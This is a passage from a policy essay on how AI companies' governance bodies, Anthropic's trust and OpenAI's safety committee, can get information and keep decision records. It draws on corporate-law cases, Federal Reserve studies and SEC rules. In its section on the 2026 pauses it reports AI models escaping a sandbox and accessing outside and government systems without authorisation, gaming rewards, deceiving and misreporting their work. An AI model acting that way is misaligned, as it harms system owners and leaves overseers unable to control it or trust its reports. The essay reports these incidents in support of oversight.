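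A fully informed principal chooses the option it prefers. If it has learned nothing, it can do nothing or accept an informed agent's recommendation, since choosing at random risks a disastrous option. Accepting the recommendation is better for the principal if their interests overlap enough. In that case, the agent's choice prevails whenever the agent is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability (1−E)e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the agent is.

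Suppose a board has a 10% chance of understanding a decision (E = 0.1) and the chief executive has a 90% chance (e = 0.9). The chief executive's choice then prevails 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The board makes its own choice 10% of the time, and in the remaining 9% nobody knows enough to act. If the chief executive held the formal authority instead, his choice would prevail whenever he was informed, or 90% of the time. The board's legal power therefore reduces how often his choice prevails by only nine percentage points. If the board's chance of being informed rose to 50%, his choice would prevail only 45% of the time.

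The 81% is not a rate of bad decisions. If the chief executive's preferred option also suits the board nine times in ten, only about 8% of all decisions go his way against the board's interests. For AI models, that 8% may include the releases that matter most, because commercial pressure and safety concerns can be highest at the same time.

The model also explains why boards investigate so little. Let B be the value to the board of its own favourite project, and α the fraction of that value it can expect from the agent's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the board's expected payoff is EB + (1−E)eαB, so each unit of E is worth (1−αe)B. If α and e are both 0.9, this is only 0.19B. A board that trusts a well-informed chief executive therefore expects to gain little from checking, and may not check enough to discover if its trust is misplaced.

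Aghion and Tirole also identified a drawback of close oversight. The more often an agent expects to be overruled, the less reason the agent has to look for good projects. This is a fair argument against giving a trust a say in everything, and for concentrating information rights on a few high-stakes decisions. But the model assumes that the principal can investigate independently, which is optimistic for boards. Trustees get most of their information from the company, so management influences how likely the trustees are to be informed (E) as well as how likely it is to be informed itself (e).

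### What OpenAI's former directors said they were not told

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

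Altman said he disagreed with her recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This explains why managers might have thought the launch too minor to report, but it does not show that they reported it. The episode is also a good argument for fixed notice rules, because nobody was required to tell the board about what became the most important product in the company's history.

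The journalist Keach Hagey gives two more specific examples in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. She writes that Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

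These accounts come largely from one side of a bitter dispute, and an outsider cannot determine whether Altman was honest. The GPT-4 example is still useful because it does not depend on his motives. Even if he was only careless or misinformed, the board would have been just as wrong until a director asked for the underlying document.

### What the board papers showed at Blue Bell and Boeing

Two Delaware cases show how outsiders can establish that safety information never reached a board. In both, shareholders obtained board papers through their legal right to inspect company records, then sued the directors.

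*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. Managers had received reports of contamination for years. The board minutes contained no evidence that managers had passed these reports on to directors, although they had shared some favourable news about food safety. No board committee was responsible for food safety, and no procedure required managers to report on it to the board. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because directors must at least try in good faith to set up a system for monitoring a risk so central to the business.

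The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing gave the shareholders more than 44,000 documents. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery found it reasonable to infer from them that the board had no regular process for hearing about aircraft safety. Managers reported to the board when they chose to, mostly about good news or business strategy. The directors held their first call about the October 2018 crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional.

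Both courts were deciding whether the claims could go ahead, so they took the shareholders' allegations as true. The parties then settled, for $60 million at Blue Bell and $237.5 million at Boeing, so neither case produced a finding after trial. Even so, the board papers showed the gaps in reporting. If a company has a real reporting system, its board papers will show safety items on the agenda at regular intervals, including bad news.

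Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, so their directors have a legal duty that gives them a reason to want such a system. Because the duty applies to directors, it does not by itself entitle Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's Foundation committee to the same reports.

### What to demand

The company should publish the text that gives the body each of these entitlements, or state that the body has no such right.

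| Entitlement | What the text should cover | Weak version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Full test reports, outside evaluators' findings, internal safety advice with any dissents, the incident log | "Relevant information", or a briefing |
| Timing | A fixed number of days before a release or major internal use, and of hours after a serious incident | "Timely" notice |
| Staff | Private meetings with any safety employee the members choose | Meetings that an executive arranges or attends |
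| Advisers and budget | Money the body controls, and technical experts it picks | Experts whom the company selects |
| Employee reports | A channel that reaches the body directly | Periodic summaries from company lawyers |
| Refusals | Written notice to every member, with a reason and a way to challenge it | No duty to disclose that anything was withheld |

The right notice period depends on what the body has to do with the information. A committee that can halt a release needs time to read the reports, question staff and get at least one technical question answered. Ten working days seems a reasonable minimum for a new flagship model, with less for minor updates. Anthropic's trustees may need longer, since they can act only through directors. Much of the period can overlap with testing if staff send the body draft results as they arrive, which would partly address companies' likely objection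 that two weeks is a long time in a competitive market. An exception for emergencies, such as an urgent security fix, is also reasonable as long as the company reports each use to the body within a day or two.

The notice should cover models the company uses internally, because a model can do harm before its release. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, is especially worried about AI systems that automate AI research, which a developer could do entirely in-house. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated that full automation was anywhere from several months to several years away. A committee told about models only when they are ready for customers would miss much of the risk that concerns him.

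An information right also cannot give the body facts that the company does not have. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing. Management could not have told the committee about the break-ins until it learned of them itself. The body should therefore be entitled to know which systems the company monitors, which it does not, and how it discovered each incident. If outsiders keep discovering incidents before the company's own staff do, the body has reason to distrust the rest of the company's briefings.

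A budget determines whether the body can use the documents. Part-time members with other careers cannot rerun a safety test. One or two technical staff who answer to the body could check whether a test supports the conclusion drawn from it and tell members which questions to ask. The company has a legitimate interest in preventing leaks and can require security checks on these staff, but it should not be able to use the checks to reject anyone who is likely to be critical.

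### Reports from employees

Employees are the main source of information that management does not control, and at OpenAI they improvised ways to get it to the board. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Ilya Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman by disappearing email. Most of the screenshots in it had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Both were among the company's most senior people, and Sutskever was a director, but they evidently had no channel they trusted.

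The memo also shows why a body needs the means to investigate. Much of it was second-hand, and directors who receive only a one-sided file must either ignore it or act on unchecked claims. With a formal process for investigating, the body could interview witnesses, ask for the original records and hear the other side before deciding.

California now requires part of such a route. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers give employees who work on serious safety risks a way to report dangers anonymously. The company must share the reports and its responses at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. Anthropic's trustees are neither officers nor directors of the company, so the law does not entitle them to see these reports. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee,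 is not a director of the commercial company either. Quarterly sharing may also come too late when a report concerns a release due the following week.

Companies could easily fill this gap by copying each report to the governance body when it arrives. A demand should cover who opens the report first, whether an executive can close the matter before the body sees it, whether confidentiality agreements let employees contact trustees or committee members directly, and how the company tells employees about the channel. Boeing's settlement, which included an ombudsperson programme for employees' safety concerns, is a precedent for such a demand.

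### What Anthropic's trustees are entitled to receive

As written, the trustees' original information rights were quite broad. Morley and colleagues, who helped draft them, describe a separate agreement that let trustees request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. Including resources helps because trustees could then ask for technical staff or money for outside advice.

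The company could refuse for certain purposes. The lawyers' examples were protecting confidential customer information and avoiding clearly unreasonable expense or effort that manifestly exceeded the benefit to the trust. The words "clearly" and "manifestly" favour the trustees, since mere inconvenience would not be enough. Customer confidentiality is more troublesome, because a report about someone misusing Claude will often identify a customer. The company could usually remove the name and send the rest, and a good agreement would require it to do so. It also matters who decides whether a refusal is justified. If the company's own lawyers decide, the trustees can only accept the refusal or put pressure on the directors.

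A larger weakness is that a right to request information only helps trustees who know what to ask for. They must suspect that a worrying test result exists before they can ask to see it. OpenAI's directors could have asked about ChatGPT's launch date at any time in 2022, but they had no reason to.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the Class T stock held by its Long-Term Benefit Trust includes "protective provisions" that require the company to give the trust advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. These provisions give the trust only a right to be notified. Readers could easily take the phrase to mean a veto, because protective provisions in ordinary venture capital deals usually let investors block an action.

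The certificate of incorporation that loops read in October 2026 gave examples of events that require notice, including the transfer of a majority of the shares or of a sufficiently capable model. Releasing a model is different from transferring it. When Anthropic offers a new Claude model through its app, customers can use the model but the company keeps it. The notice rule might therefore cover handing a model to another company but not an ordinary launch, however dangerous. The current charter's definition of "transfer", or any separate item on releases, should settle whether a launch requires notice.

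Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing dangerous capabilities, has partly covered launches. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model after assessing its capabilities. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the underlying report and any feedback with the board and the trust. The trustees received the right documents, but only after the decision, and the policy set no minimum interval before launch, so an email an hour beforehand would have complied. The company also had to consult the trust before the board changed the policy.

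Anyone assessing Anthropic should check whether the current version keeps these duties and whether the trust agreement repeats them. If a right exists only in a company policy, the board can remove it after a consultation. The 2024 policy also let employees report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and gave them a route to the board for complaints about that officer. It did not give employees a direct route to the trustees.

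The trustees might also get information from the trust's directors. By loops' count, the trust elected both directors on the board's safety and risk committee. But directors generally owe the company confidentiality, so they may need permission to share what they learn with the trustees. According to Anthropic's filing, the board's chair is Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Chairs usually have a large say over the agenda, so management has influence over what the directors hear too. The Standard names Reed Hastings, another of the trust's directors, as lead independent director, a role that often includes running meetings without executives. The company should disclose whether he can add items to the agenda and call such meetings, and whether directors may brief the trustees on what they hear there.

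Rijo's inventory of the filing's exhibits includes the trust agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but no separate information agreement between the company and the trustees, so it is unclear where the current one is. Anthropic may have moved its terms into the trust agreement, replaced it, or left it out of the filing. Investors' rights agreements typically entitle large investors to regular financial reports without having to ask. If Anthropic's does, the company could hardly argue that regular safety reports to its trustees would be impractical.

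### What OpenAI's committee is entitled to receive

OpenAI lets two members of its Safety and Security Committee observe the commercial company's board meetings. Under the memorandum with California, Kolter has full observation rights at those meetings and access to the information the board receives about AI safety, the Associated Press reported in November 2025. The other observer, Christiano, was on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021, as Raj notes, so he has the background to notice what a presentation leaves out.

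An observer can listen and usually speak, but cannot vote or force an item onto the agenda. Observers' rights normally come from a contract, which often lets the company exclude them from discussions that involve its lawyers or sensitive subjects. After a serious safety incident, much of the important discussion may involve lawyers. The demand should therefore ask for the exclusion clause and for how many meetings, or parts of meetings, each observer missed because of it. It should also ask whether Christiano's rights come from the memorandum, like Kolter's, or from an arrangement the company could end.

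Observing the board also reveals only what the board itself receives. The chief executive or his delegate approves releases, so a release may never appear on the board's agenda. The committee needs to receive the internal Safety Advisory Group's recommendation directly, at the same time as the chief executive. Otherwise Altman could approve and launch a model before anyone with the power to halt it had read the advice.

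Outside evaluators might give the committee information that does not depend on management. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. This gap is a good reason to ask for written terms whenever a company describes access with an appealing phrase. Whatever access the evaluators get, OpenAI should disclose whether they can send findings directly to the committee, including findings the company disputes.

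Christiano wrote on joining that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard applies to his own committee too. Outsiders have good reason to respect his expertise, but they cannot verify that he receives the information he needs unless OpenAI publishes his rights to it and some record of whether it honours them.

### How information rights fail in practice

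A company can comply with the wording of an information right and still leave the body poorly informed. The most common way is to give the body a summary written by managers, which can omit important facts without saying anything false. Blue Bell's directors heard accurate good news about food safety while the contamination reports stayed with management. A company could show whether this is happening by publishing a list of the types of document the body received before each major release and who wrote each one. If the list contains only slides from the executive team, the body has seen only management's view of the tests.

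Late delivery is easier to detect. The company can publish the dates when the body received the full safety report, when management approved the release, and when the model launched. Publishing these dates reveals nothing about the model itself. If the report regularly arrives after the approval, the body is learning of decisions instead of helping to shape them. The delivery date should be when the body received the complete report, because a company could otherwise count something as minor as a calendar invitation as delivery.

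Sending a governance body too much material can hinder its oversight as much as sending too little. Anthropic's published safety reports on new models have run to more than 200 pages, and the internal evidence behind them is presumably much longer. A part-time trustee who has a weekend to read all of it has full access but little chance of finding the one test that matters. Outsiders would learn more from how many days of expert work the body commissioned from people who do not report to management than from the page count, since thorough reports are also long. If the body commissioned none, its members probably relied on the company to explain the documents.

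A governance body may also not use its information rights. The company and the body should jointly publish how many requests the body made each year, how many the company refused, and how long the company took to answer. Without the number of requests, readers can't tell whether a year without refusals means that the company answered every request or that the body made none.

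## Asking for records of safety reviews and delayed releases

A governance body can have clear powers and receive information promptly but never use either. To find out whether it has used them, outsiders need decision records, which are dated entries showing what the body reviewed, what it decided and what the company then did.

Such records would have been especially useful in August and September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that they had paused some training or held back a model for safety reasons. Governance bodies supposedly exist to influence decisions like these, but none of the three companies credited a trust, board or committee in its public explanation.

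### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical cyber capabilities. It was pausing internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

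On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout, named no board or committee, and described only staff as able to stop work. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. This rule covers single tasks, but OpenAI did not say who paused a whole category of training.

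Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman defended the slowdown on X, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. Management therefore probably made the decision, though a committee could also have pressed him to do it.

The decisions to restart are a better test of the committee because managers most want to go ahead at that point. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and published a *Safety overview* (2026) the same day. OpenAI did not disclose in either document whether its safety committee, the SSC, had reviewed the restart or the release.

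Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It is unclear whose confidence counts. On 28 September the company announced that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision simply to OpenAI. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision.

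The evidence that the SSC has acted on other occasions is better. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony and adds that Kolter reported no pushback. Testimony in a contested trial deserves more weight than a press statement, although OpenAI also had an interest in showing the court that its nonprofit had real power. Kolter also said that the committee's requests for more data before its "final review" had often delayed models. This suggests that OpenAI waits for the committee in practice before releasing models, whatever the documents require.

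The dates of the two formal requests and the reasons for them are still not public, so outsiders cannot match either request to a model. Kolter called them requests, and a company that agrees to a request has not shown that it would obey an order to halt a release.

Anthropic disclosed several slowdowns together on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its production training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for about a month. After the summer's incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, it paused external cyber evaluations. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic told Axios that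 the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

The public therefore knows why Anthropic paused, but not who decided. The company said its security team started a drive in April to strengthen its defences. The drive took priority over other work, and about 150 product engineers were temporarily reassigned. The company did not mention the trust or the board. Nobody would expect trustees to rule on three days of training, but a well-run board would at least have heard about a month-long freeze and a large reassignment of staff.

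Anthropic's dates are also too vague to check. According to Axios, Anthropic said in mid-August that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. That statement is consistent with pausing some training environments, since other work on the same models can continue. But Anthropic did not publish the start and end dates of the "several weeks", so outsiders cannot tell whether the pause on training environments was already under way when it made the statement.

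The only account of Meta's delay comes from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote on 15 September that the company had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces his post in English, including the line "We just did it as part of our day-to-day work." This suggests that managers made the decision, which is consistent with Meta's position because the company doesn't claim that a separate body controls its AI releases. Zuckerberg did not specify which version of Muse he meant or when the delay began.

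The governance bodies may still have been active, since companies write announcements to reassure customers and investors and may leave out a committee that did a great deal. But the announcements show only that the companies' managers were willing to stop some work. Managers may do this out of conviction, to avoid liability, or to protect a coming share sale, and they would have these reasons even if the trust and the committee did not exist. Someone testing a claim about a governance body needs a case in which managers wanted to proceed, the body objected, and the company did as the body asked.

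### What each entry should contain

The company should log every important safety decision, including those the body took no part in. Otherwise the log will cover only the matters management chose to bring to the body. Four kinds of event should trigger an entry: the release of a new flagship model, a delay or pause for safety reasons, the restart of paused work, and a serious incident.

An incident needs an entry even if the company decides to carry on. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which the company patched before resuming cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face came afterwards. A log of pauses would leave out both decisions to continue, which may have mattered more than any pause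 that followed. The public does not know whether anyone told the SSC about either decision. Including them, OpenAI would have needed to make at least eight entries for late June to the end of September.

The table divides each field by who should see it and when. "At once" means within five working days of the decision.

| Field | Public at once | Public after a delay | Auditor only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
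| Entry number | Yes, in an unbroken sequence | | |
| Model or training run | Name, or a code name if unannounced | Real name, at launch or after a year | Technical description |
| Papers | Date the complete set arrived | Types of document and authors' roles | The papers |
| Review | Date, and members present | | Minutes |
| Recommendations | Whether management wanted to proceed | What each internal group advised | Full advice, with staff names |
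| Body's decision | One of six fixed terms | Reasons | |
| Power used | The clause relied on | | |
| Conditions | Subject and deadline | Full text | Details that would help attackers |
| Dissent | Number of members | Their reasons | Names, unless a member agrees to publication |
| What the company did | Complied, partly complied or refused, with the date | Supporting evidence | Test results |
| Release or restart | Date | | |

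The six terms for the body's decision could be "not consulted", "informed only", "no objection", "approved with conditions", "delay requested" and "halt ordered". Fixed terms stop a company from describing a briefing as a review. They also distinguish the requests that Kolter described from the orders that OpenAI's memorandum with California allows.

Recommendations are the most informative field because they show whether the body changed anything. Halting a model that managers had already given up on doesn't test a committee's authority. The entry should therefore record management's position before the review, with a date, so that nobody can change it later to match the outcome.

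If each entry cited the clause relied on, the entries would help to settle what the committee can control. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security" matters, and therefore where the SSC's approval right applies. A release clearly counts, but a training run might not, in which case the pauses of August and September may have been outside the committee's formal authority. The group wants OpenAI to publish the nonprofit board's written resolution on the scope of that authority. Until it does, the cited clauses would gradually show what the scope is.

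Anthropic's trustees cannot halt a release, so they need a slightly different form. Their entries would mostly record what notice they received, what they asked the directors to do, and whether they replaced any of them. The board's safety and risk committee should keep its own log. If trustees objected to a launch and the directors approved it anyway, readers could follow the disagreement across both logs.

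Companies have fair reasons to withhold some of these records. Publishing the full conditions on a release could reveal weaknesses in a model's defences to attackers, and naming an unannounced model would tip off competitors. Using a code name and delaying publication by a year address most of the commercial concern, because models become outdated quickly. OpenAI, for example, planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. At a listed company, halting a flagship model could also move the share price, which is a reason to publish the outcome promptly and to everyone at once, before insiders can trade on it.

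When companies correct an entry, they should add the correction and keep the original. OpenAI already does something similar for its test results. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated change log, where the company disclosed on 22 September that it had revised some health-benchmark scores because of a faulty configuration.

### A sample record for GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra suits a trial entry because OpenAI explained its decision to shelve the release more fully than companies usually do. Jain said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work to users. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and misreported what it had done in some tests. The entry below is for the SSC.

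| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Entry number | NOT PUBLIC |
| Model or training run | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026 |
| Date complete papers arrived | NOT PUBLIC |
| Date of review, members present | NOT PUBLIC, including whether a review took place |
| Staff recommendation | Researchers raised concerns. The Safety Advisory Group's advice is NOT PUBLIC |
| Management's position before the review | NOT PUBLIC |
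| Committee's decision | NOT PUBLIC |
| Power used | NOT PUBLIC |
| Conditions for a later release | General aims only: staying within scope and reporting honestly. Any conditions the committee set are NOT PUBLIC |
| Dissent | NOT PUBLIC |
| What the company did | Announced on 28 September that it would not release the model as planned |
| Release date | None given in the announcement |

The public knows what the company did, but almost nothing about what the committee did. The announcement fits two very different histories equally well. In one, Jain's team advised against release, Altman agreed, and the committee read about it afterwards. In the other, Altman wanted to launch in October with extra monitoring, and the committee refused. The second would be the best evidence so far that someone at OpenAI can overrule its chief executive on a model.

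OpenAI could settle most of this without revealing any secrets by publishing a few lines giving the date of the review, management's position, the committee's decision and the number of dissenters. If the committee was not consulted, that is worth knowing too. It need not be damaging, since a committee has no reason to halt a model that managers have already withdrawn.

### Meta's Oversight Board as a precedent

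Meta's Oversight Board, whose governing documents are public, already keeps something close to a public decision record. It publishes its full decisions on individual posts, including its reasons and often the view of a minority of members, without naming them. Meta must respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations within 60 days but can reject them. The board then tracks what Meta does about each recommendation.

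A 2023 case shows why orders and advice should be tracked separately. Meta's Oversight Board ruled that Meta should take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts. Anyone recording the case as a single decision could have classed Meta's response as either compliance or defiance.

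By the board's count in December 2025, Meta had implemented about 75% of more than 300 recommendations. That is encouraging for a body that can't enforce its advice, but the board's tracker distinguishes changes that Meta has demonstrated with published information from changes that Meta only reports or describes as work it was already doing. Any total that combines these categories relies partly on Meta's word. The percentage also gives every recommendation equal weight, so translating a set of rules into another language counts as much as changing how Meta treats a head of government.

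The count also covers only the questions that the board considered. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and departing from its regular procedure. This did not lower the compliance rate, which cannot include advice that the company never sought. Entries marked "not consulted" would fill this gap in an AI company's log.

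Cost is another reason for caution. Restoring or removing a post costs Meta very little, whereas holding back a flagship model for three months might cost an AI developer a great deal of revenue. A high compliance rate on inexpensive decisions is weak evidence that a company would comply with an expensive one. An AI company's record should therefore clearly identify the few decisions that delayed a major release, instead of combining them with routine advice in one percentage.

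### Whether publication would chill debate

Committee members who expect outsiders to read their words may stop voicing doubts, and a safety committee works less well when its members argue less. The US Federal Reserve offers unusually good evidence on this. For years its staff taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, to help them write the minutes. Most members did not realise that the staff also kept typed transcripts. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that the transcripts existed, and the Fed began publishing them with a five-year delay. Researchers could then compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they knew otherwise.

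Ellen Meade and David Stasavage did this in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They read transcripts from before and after the change and recorded whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Members became less willing to do so once they knew the public would eventually read the transcripts. Greenspan chaired the committee throughout, so a change of leader cannot explain the result. Other influences, such as changes in the economy that made his proposals less controversial, are harder to exclude.

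Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat tried to avoid that problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They reasoned that newer members have the most to gain from impressing outsiders, so they should react most strongly to publication. They compared how newer and more experienced members changed after 1993, which removes any influence that affected both groups equally. To measure what members talked about, they used software that groups words into topics by how often they occur together.

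They found two opposing effects. In the part of the meeting about the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more data, as if they had prepared harder. In the debate over interest rates, they participated less and were less inclined to challenge the chairman's position. To weigh these effects, the researchers measured how much colleagues later spoke about the topics each member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the gain from better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

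These results do not refute the objection as it applies to transcripts. Neither study shows whether the Fed set better interest rates as a result. A trustee of an AI company may also be more exposed to pressure than a Fed governor, because Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms while governors can serve terms of up to 14 years.

But the Fed was already publishing its decisions and votes, including the names of dissenters, before 1993. Researchers studied the effects of releasing what members said. Their studies are therefore evidence against publishing a safety committee's discussions, but do little to weaken the case for publishing its outcomes. The Fed now announces its decisions the same day, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases transcripts after five years. The Bank of England waits eight years to release transcripts, and transcribes only the meetings at which members reach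 their decisions, so they can still think aloud in private beforehand. A decision record would disclose less than either bank does, since it includes no transcript.

However, votes alone would hide too much disagreement. In an earlier study of the same transcripts, Meade found that Fed members disagreed with the proposed interest rate in discussion about 30% of the time, but formally dissented only about 7.5% of the time. Members evidently thought many disagreements were not worth a public vote against the chairman. The dissent field should therefore let members register reservations without voting against the decision, and the company should publish the number of reservations without names.

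Lawyers may do more than shy members to make records less useful. Shareholders used internal papers against the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing, so a cautious lawyer might advise a committee to write down as little as possible. A short form with dates and fixed terms limits this problem because it contains little that can be watered down. It also makes omissions easy to see. A company that leaves the date of a review blank has to explain why, and if no review took place, a court may find that more troubling than anything the committee could have written about it.

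## Asking for an annual governance report and prompt notice of changes

A company should publish an annual governance report covering facts that a log of individual safety decisions leaves out, such as who sat on the body during the year, how often it met and which seats were empty. It should also announce changes to the body's members or rules within days. Companies listed on US stock exchanges already do both for their boards of directors, so a drafter can adapt those rules line by line to cover a company's trust or safety committee.

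### What listed companies must report about their boards

Before shareholders vote at an annual meeting, a listed company sends them a proxy statement containing required facts about the board. Most of these requirements come from Regulation S-K, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) set of standard disclosures. Schedule 14A, a separate SEC form, covers the votes.

| What the company must disclose | Rule | The same line for a trust or safety committee |
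| --- | --- | --- |
| Which directors are independent, and which relationships the board considered in deciding this | Item 407(a) | Which members are independent of management and investors, with their employers, grants, holdings and family ties |
| Any arrangement with another person that led to a director's selection, naming that person | Item 401(a) | Who elected or approved each member, and each director the body is responsible for |
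| What kind of person recommended each new nominee, such as the chief executive or a search firm | Item 407(c) | Who first proposed each new member |
| The experience that qualifies each director | Item 401(e) | The same, with technical knowledge of AI safety listed separately |
| The number of board meetings, and the name of any director who attended fewer than 75% of board and committee meetings | Item 407(b) | The number of formal meetings, and each member's attendance |
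| The members, functions and meeting counts of the audit, nominating and pay committees | Item 407(b) | The same for the safety committee |
| The board's leadership structure and its role in overseeing risk | Item 407(h) | Which safety risks the body reviews, and who reports to it |
| Directors' pay | Item 402(k) | Members' pay, and the body's budget and staff |
| The vote each proposal needs, and how the company counts abstentions | Schedule 14A, Item 21 | The votes the body needs to act, and the votes others need to overrule it |

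The SEC has been reviewing Regulation S-K, aiming to shorten it, so a drafter should check the current text before quoting an item number. A demand that describes the fact to be disclosed, and mentions the rule only as a precedent, will still make sense if the SEC changes the rule.

The line on selection arrangements is the most useful for a company like Anthropic. Outsiders spent months working out which of its directors the trust had elected, though the company could have disclosed this in one sentence per director.

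The 75% rule needs adjusting before anyone applies it to safety, because it combines a director's board and committee meetings into a single figure. Suppose the board meets 8 times in a year and its safety committee 12 times. A director who attends every board meeting but only 7 safety committee meetings has attended 15 out of 20, exactly 75%, so the company does not have to name them. Yet they missed 5 of the meetings that matter most here. A demand should ask the company to report safety committee attendance separately.

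Item 407(b) also requires meeting counts only for the audit, nominating and pay committees, or for committees that do the same work under other names. A company could therefore comply without disclosing how often its safety committee met.

Anthropic's prospectus already had to cover directors' independence, selection, pay and shareholdings. On the cover of its filing, Anthropic did not claim to be an "emerging growth company" or a "smaller reporting company", either of which would let it disclose less. But a prospectus does not have to include meeting counts or attendance, which should first appear in the proxy statement for Anthropic's first annual meeting as a listed company, probably in 2027.

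According to Financial Express, the revised prospectus lists 245,259,100 Class A shares for Dario Amodei and similar figures for the other six founders, but no rule requires Anthropic to disclose how many times its trustees met.

### What listed companies must announce within days

Some changes cannot wait for the next annual meeting. A listed company announces them on Form 8-K, usually within four business days.

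| Event | What the company must file | Equivalent notice for a trust or safety committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A director leaves before the end of a term | The date, and the circumstances if the director left over a disagreement that an executive knew about | The date, and the member's own statement on whether a disagreement played a part |
| A new director joins other than by a vote at a shareholder meeting | The date, any arrangement behind the selection, and committee seats | The same, plus who proposed the member |
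| The company changes its charter or bylaws, and has not already disclosed the change in a proxy statement | The effective date, and a description of the old and new provisions | Any change to the trust agreement, committee charter, information rights or settlement with a regulator |
| Shareholders vote at a meeting | The number of votes for and against, and of abstentions | Any vote to change, bypass or abolish the body's powers |

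The rule on disagreements is the best model for a trust because it prevents management from giving the only account of why a critic left. If a director resigns in protest and writes to the company about it, the company has to file the letter. It must also show the director its own account of the circumstances and file any reply.

When a director leaves quietly, the company has to disclose only the departure and its date. A governance body could improve on this by asking every departing member whether a disagreement with the company contributed to their decision to leave. If other members answer, a refusal is noticeable, and a member who leaves for family reasons can say no without giving details. The company should also promise that no confidentiality agreement will prevent an honest answer.

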